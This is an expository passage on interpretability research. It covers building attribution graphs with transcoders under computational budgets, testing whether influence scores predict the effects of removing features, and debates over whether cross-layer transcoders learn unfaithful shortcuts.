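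*DifFRACT* uses the same idea to explain a single target feature. It scores each unexpanded feature v by

score(v) = Σ over all expanded nodes u of |D(u, v)| · reach(u),

where D(u, v) is the direct attribution from v to u. The reach of u is its influence on the target through the expanded nodes, or 1 if u is the target itself. The attribution in this formula is not divided by the total input of u, so features that feed into nodes with large inputs get higher scores than their influence would justify.

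In the five-node example, the first pass expands T and finds A and B, with scores of 4 and 6. The second pass expands B and finds the edges from E and feature A. B has a reach of 0.6, so A's score rises to 4 + 2 × 0.6 = 5.2. If the budget allows only two passes, A remains unexpanded and counts as an error.

| Source | Influence after two passes | Influence in the full graph |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding E | 0.43 | 0.86 |
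| Error node R | Not found | 0.14 |
| Feature A, counted as an error | 0.57 | – |

E seems to have only half its true influence because its path through A is missing. A third pass, from A, would complete the graph.

The random walk from the section on pruning shows how large such mistakes can be. In a partial graph, the walk stops when it reaches an unexpanded feature. Expanding more features lets some walks continue and leaves their earlier steps unchanged, so a node's estimated influence never falls. The true value exceeds the estimate by at most the probability that the walk stops at an unexpanded feature. In the example, this probability is 0.57, and the estimate for E is too low by 0.43.

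A program could use this probability to decide when to stop. Ameisen and colleagues and *DifFRACT* instead stop at a fixed number of nodes, so the accuracy of the graph can vary from prompt to prompt. The bound applies only to unsigned influence, because with signed weights a newly discovered path can raise or lower the total by any amount.

### A budget of 1,000 passes

Greedy construction is essential for image generators because every image patch has its own position. The main model in *DifFRACT* has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. Even the sparsest image transcoder averages 82 active features per position, so the 16 layers studied contain more than 1.3 million active image features. At one second per pass, expanding all of them would take about 15 days.

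*DifFRACT* stops after 1,000 passes and expands 50 features per round, so it updates the scores about 20 times. Building one graph and running the experiments that test its predictions takes 30 to 60 minutes on an H100, with a median of 40. The algorithm computes the reach by inverting a matrix of only the expanded nodes. With 1,000 nodes, this takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations, a negligible part of the total.

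The table gives the median size of the graphs at each stage.

| Stage | Nodes, image target | Edges, image target | Nodes, text target | Edges, text target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging positions | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

At most about 1,000 of the original nodes are expanded features. The rest are inputs and errors at individual positions, and most of the reduction in nodes comes from merging them. Because only expanded nodes have incoming edges, the matrix for a typical image target needs about 1,000 rows instead of 10,356. This reduces its size from about 430 MB to 41 MB.

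*DifFRACT* combines the unexpanded features at each layer and position into a truncation error, separate from the transcoders' own errors. If most of a target's input comes from truncation errors, the number of passes was too small, but more passes would not help if most of it comes from transcoder errors. In a test with 30 targets, going from 500 to 1,500 passes increased the average size of the pruned graph from 317 to 652 nodes but improved its predictions only modestly.

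### Tracing circuits on a single GPU

The library *circuit-tracer* also limits the number of nodes. Hanna and colleagues explain that without a limit, long prompts would slow the calculation and make the adjacency matrix "prohibitively large". At 235 active features per token, a prompt would reach the default limit of 7,500 feature nodes after 32 tokens.

According to Hanna and colleagues' documentation, the library runs 256 backward passes at a time by default, so 7,500 features take 30 batches. The matrix for these features occupies 225 MB. Inverting it would take about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, which a modern GPU can do in seconds at most, so at this size the choice of procedure for adding up the paths has little effect on the computation time.

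The transcoders need much more memory. One of the cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B has 2.5 million features. The model has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. If the features are spread evenly over the layers, each feature writes to 13.5 layers on average and needs a separate decoder vector for each layer. The decoders then contain about 78 billion numbers, roughly 30 times as many as the model has parameters, and take up 156 GB at 2 bytes per number.

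A graph needs only the decoder vectors of active features, so the library keeps the decoders on disk by default and loads the ones it needs. A prompt with 10,000 different active features would use 0.4% of the decoders in this example, or about 0.6 GB. Hanna and colleagues report that the model and its transcoders together need about as much GPU memory as the model alone. They recommend at least 15 GB for Gemma-2-2B, an amount available on Google's free Colab service, and up to 40 GB for larger models. More memory lets the library run larger batches and finish sooner.

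### Larger models

When Hanna and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, the library supported models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. Its documentation for version 0.5.0 also lists GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion. The transcoders for Gemma 3 come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a collection of sparse networks for interpreting those models.

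Support for the larger models came in stages. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, the library's release notes, version 0.3.0 of January 2026 added a second backend, NNsight, which supports models that the original backend does not. Gemma 3 requires NNsight, which is slower and uses memory less efficiently than the original. At first, users could view graphs only for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 models and some of the 1-billion-parameter ones, because the example texts needed to interpret the features of larger models were not yet available.

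Version 0.3.1, released a week later, corrected how the library computed error nodes for transcoders with a skip connection, a direct linear route from input to output. The mistake had made the error nodes and their outgoing edges too large in some graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3, so graphs made with these transcoders before the correction understate how much the features explain. Version 0.5.0, released in April 2026, added transcoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each position, which makes the number of feature nodes depend only on the length of the prompt.

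### Training the transcoders and reading the graphs

Researchers have to train the transcoders before they can build a graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 hours on an H100 for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter model. Researchers do this training once per model and can then build any number of graphs.

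Computing the graphs can still take longer in total than training the transcoders. *DifFRACT* trained up to six transcoders at a time, which took about ten hours on an H100, so all 32 took somewhat more than 50 hours. The search for interesting cases then involved about 150 graphs, which took about 100 hours at 40 minutes each.

Reading a graph also takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate quoted in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The person has to inspect the features and group similar ones by hand. Many of these hours may be unproductive, since Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

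## Do path sums predict what happens when a feature is removed?

Influence scores describe the local replacement model, which is guaranteed to match the original model only when nothing is changed. To test the scores, researchers remove a feature from the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. So far, influence has ranked these effects fairly well, but it predicts their size poorly, and its predictions get worse the more layers an effect passes through.

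### How to remove a feature that writes to many layers

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, and removing it by subtracting its decoder vector at each of these layers while the model runs can count an effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model, layer 3 produces its part only in response to layer 2. Subtracting the feature at layer 2 weakens the output of layer 3, and subtracting it at layer 3 weakens that output a second time.

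Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record the output of every MLP.
2. Choose a range of layers and subtract the feature's contribution from the recorded MLP outputs in that range.
3. Run the model again with the MLPs in the range fixed at these new values, and let the later MLPs respond normally.

Attention patterns also keep their original values. Each subtraction now counts once, because the MLPs inside the range cannot react to each other.

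The result depends on where the range ends. A short range leaves some of the feature's output in place, while a long one blocks the responses the experiment is meant to observe. In the example where the model completes an acronym with "DAG", features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through other features from layer 13 onwards. If the range covers those layers, the intermediate features can't pass the change on. If it covers the whole model, every MLP output is fixed, so the experiment can't test anything.

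Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond. But it encodes and decodes the features repeatedly, and the errors build up.

### Influence, direct edges and activation

Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature on 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's output with KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. They tried different layer ranges and compared the logarithm of the change with the logarithms of three possible predictors. The feature's influence on the output correlated most strongly with the change, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the logit and then its activation.

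Influence differs from direct edge weight mainly by including paths through other features, so these paths seem to carry useful information. The comparison did not include the signed path sum, which would be the natural prediction of the effect of removing a feature from a linear network.

They also tested pairs of features. For each feature they removed, they measured the relative change in the activation of every later feature and compared it with the removed feature's influence on that later feature. They ignored the sign of the change because influence has no sign. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. It is 1 if both quantities put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

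### Effects that the experiment guarantees

Some of this agreement is almost automatic, because an experiment with fixed attention uses the same linear weights as the graph's direct edges. If the patching range ends at the target feature's layer, the experiment will always confirm the edge.

The informative results are therefore effects that pass through several steps. Suppose a graph shows that feature F excites G, G excites H, and H promotes a certain word. If removing F weakens G, that is little evidence for the graph, but if H also weakens and the word becomes less likely, the result supports the graph, because the original model's MLPs had to pass the change on.

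The correlation of 0.72 includes both direct and indirect effects. In that experiment, the range always ran from the removed feature's layer to two layers later. Targets within the range could show only direct effects, although influence also counts longer paths. Only targets beyond the range could test those paths.

Case studies give more direct, though mostly qualitative, evidence about longer paths. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features handles the final digits and another the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. As the graph predicted, this suppressed the later features for the sum's last digit but left most of those for its size intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the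 same reasoning would suggest 92.

In these case studies, the researchers usually change several features at once, check only whether the effects go in the expected direction, and use the layer range that gives the largest effect. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change an answer, so they reverse the features or multiply them by a larger negative number. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature for saying a word with "A" in second place had little effect on the answer, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect. The experiments can therefore confirm that a mechanism exists without showing that the graph gives the correct strength for it.

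### Why rankings hold up better than sizes

Influence is a share of absolute inputs, so it would not measure the size of an effect even if the replacement model were perfect. The five-node example shows this for feature B, which has an activation of 3 and a threshold of zero.

| Node removed | Influence on B | B's new activation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.929 | 0 | 100% |
| A | 0.286 | 5 | 67% |
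| R | 0.071 | 3.5 | 17% |

Influence ranks the three effects correctly, but for A and R the actual change is more than twice the influence. This is because B's inputs partly cancel, so their absolute values add up to 7 while B's activation is only 3. In other cases, cancellation between paths can also make the ranking wrong.

Rankings are also easier to get right when effects vary widely. If one effect is a hundred times larger than another, predictions that are wrong by a factor of three still rank the two correctly.

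The size of an effect also depends on what replaces the removed part. *FlyHack* (2026) examined a vision model whose connections follow a map of real neural wiring. It compared attribution scores with the effects of replacing each connection individually with zero, an average, or a value from a different input. The scores ranked the important connections highly in every case, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the kind of replacement assumed in calculating them.

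### A test on an image generator

*DifFRACT* tested influence in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], using the graphs for 86 target features. From each graph, it took the 30 features with the most total influence on other features, giving 870 ordered pairs per graph. It subtracted each feature's contribution from the original model at the position where the feature was active, then measured the change in the input to each of the other 29. The rest of the model, including its attention, could respond to the change, unlike in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues.

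The correlations leave out pairs where both the influence and the effect were practically zero. This should remove at least half of the pairs, since a later feature cannot affect an earlier one.

| Measure | Image targets (51) | Text targets (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.676 | 0.545 |
| Range over graphs | 0.346–0.895 | 0.323–0.730 |
| Mean Pearson correlation | 0.769 | 0.744 |

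Averaged over all 86 graphs, the Spearman correlation between influence and actual effect is 0.62, and the Pearson correlation is 0.76. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, is higher because it depends mostly on the few pairs with the largest values, and influence predicts the strongest effects well. Among weaker pairs with about the same influence, the actual effects can differ by a factor of ten or more, which lowers the Spearman correlation. So influence is better at separating strong effects from weak ones than at ordering the weak ones.

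The 86 targets came from the paper's own case studies, so they are not an independent sample. The researchers kept graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, and these may be more accurate than most. But they did not choose the pairs within each graph by hand.

Raising the budget from 500 to 1,500 backward passes increased the mean Spearman correlation on 30 targets from 0.658 to 0.691. Missing nodes therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement, unless the important ones are very hard to find.

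### How errors grow from layer to layer

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change at a single token position in this model and in the original, then compared how activations changed at each later layer. Each change either altered an earlier feature or added a vector to the residual stream, which was either a feature's encoder vector or a random one. They kept attention patterns fixed in both models.

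One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two results was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared distance of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times their squared length, so the results are consistent with the replacement model getting the size of the change about right, but not its direction.

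The errors grew considerably over further layers. The predicted directions of the changes gradually became less accurate, while the predicted sizes could become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization causes the errors in size. The original model recalculates its normalization denominators after a change, which limits the size of the effect, but the replacement model keeps them fixed.

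*One Nonlinearity Left* separates two sources of error in its eight-layer toy model. It reverses the sign of a feature in an early layer and compares the linear prediction with what the toy model did, first with normalization as usual and then with its denominators fixed.

| Layers after the change | Cosine similarity | Normalised error | Error with fixed denominators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
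| 2 | 0.796 | 0.370 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.601 |
| 6 | 0.483 | 0.772 | 0.736 |

At one layer, normalization causes all of the error. At two or more layers, over 90% of the error remains even when the denominators are held fixed, because features switch on or off. About 20 of the 96 features in each layer crossed their thresholds.

This does not rule out the explanation by Ameisen and colleagues, because the experiments cover different errors. Their replacement model could switch features on and off after a change, so it avoided the main error in the toy model. The toy model consists entirely of transcoder features, so it has no real MLPs for the transcoders to misrepresent. A prediction from an attribution graph can contain both errors, as well as errors from changes in attention, which neither experiment included.

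### Influence compared with other ways of choosing features

In practice, it matters whether influence finds better features than simpler methods do. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) compared several methods on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Friedman and Song edited the model's weights to change one fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and built attribution graphs before and after the edit. Their own method looks for features that appear or disappear between the two graphs and ranks them by how much their influence and activation change.

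They then returned to the unedited model and changed the selected features as a group. They tried to raise the new answer's logit by strengthening features, and to lower the old answer's logit by suppressing or reversing them. The table shows the change in the logit, relative to the average over all tokens, across 24 edits. It compares features selected by the edit with the same number selected by influence alone. The filter removes features that change no more than they do on prompts about other facts.

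| Goal | Selected by the edit | Selected by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, with filter | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, with filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Influence matched or beat the more complicated method at finding features that support the existing answer, but was worse at finding features that produce a different one. The second finding fits Birardi and Paulo's results, in which the most influential features rarely changed an answer to the intended one. Each result uses the strength and layer range that worked best for that group of features, so it measures what the features can do when pushed hard rather than the effect of simply removing them.

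Friedman and Song also tested features ranked by activation and features chosen at random. Both sets moved the logit much less than the features selected by the edit. They did not test a gradient-based ranking, which would need only one backward pass.

*DifFRACT* compared graph-based selection with a different baseline, which chose features that are active together with the target. The task was to overcome the image model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. When both methods changed the same number of features, graph-based selection destroyed the object less often than the baseline. It also corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone did. The judges did not know which method had produced each image.

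### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A transcoder can produce the right output by a different route from the model's. Lange and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a small network they designed. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second combines them.

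A cross-layer transcoder trained on the network reproduced both layers perfectly but never used a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table for combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, breaking the connection that lets the second layer read the first layer's results destroys the answer, but a graph built from this transcoder would make that connection appear unnecessary. Per-layer transcoders learned both steps of the computation.

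Lange and colleagues argue that the training objective encourages such shortcuts. The objective penalizes each active feature according to the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, so one feature that writes to four layers incurs about half the penalty of four separate features.

They found signs of the same problem in real models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the top logit came from cross-layer features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions came about equally from all layers.

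Lange and colleagues also studied how Gemma-2-2B completes a memorized software licence with the word "sell". Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features changed the answer to "selling". The features were also active in other texts and had a similar effect in an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer graph, which made the answer look purely memorized.

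A commenter on their post objected that a different route matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on such inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on all inputs and still be different computations. The difference matters for predicting what happens after an intermediate feature is removed, even if the outputs always agree.

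Another reader thought the licence example might show only that the transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the training objective makes the transcoder likely to miss features of this kind. But they acknowledge that nobody knows the true computation in Gemma, so the cross-layer graph could be the correct one. Their toy network also has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn.

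The most direct counterevidence comes from tests of the whole replacement model, where Ameisen and colleagues found similar cosine similarities for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error one layer after a change, but at the largest size their errors then grew slightly faster. So skipping steps does not seem to make cross-layer transcoders much worse on average, though it could still mislead in individual cases.

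Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the decoder vectors for each layer separately, or letting features write only to nearby layers. A reader had tried separate penalties while training transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

Tests on known mechanisms have had mixed results. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied cross-layer transcoders to GPT-2's completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire found features that were most active before larger numbers, but some promoted similar years regardless of the starting year. One feature could promote 62 even when the war started in 1790. Goodfire notes that this measures each feature alone, while the full model combines many.

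### Features without a counterpart in the model

Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) trained a transcoder on a network that computes the absolute value of each entry in its input vector. When one input vector made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole vector, although the network processed it like any other. The feature made the transcoder sparser without affecting its accuracy on the training data.

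As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian (how its output responds to small changes in the input) as well as its output. This removed the false feature in the toy example. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and expects a perfect match to be undesirable in real models, where neurons help represent several features at once.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined the Jacobians of real transcoders and found that many features closely match a single MLP neuron in both what they read and what they write. Across 13 openly available transcoders, these features generally account for around half of all feature activations in late layers. They also account for most of the agreement between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. The remaining features agree less well and vary more between training runs,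 so edges through them may predict the effects of interventions less reliably.

This raises the question of whether graphs should use neurons instead. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction to their combined output. The resulting model matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely than a model using transcoders did, but it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders better on both measures, but their comparison used neurons without the correction.

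Transcoders still have advantages over neurons, especially for very specific concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost no cases for neurons. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons when 10 to 100 units were active per token, but another common type of transcoder did not.
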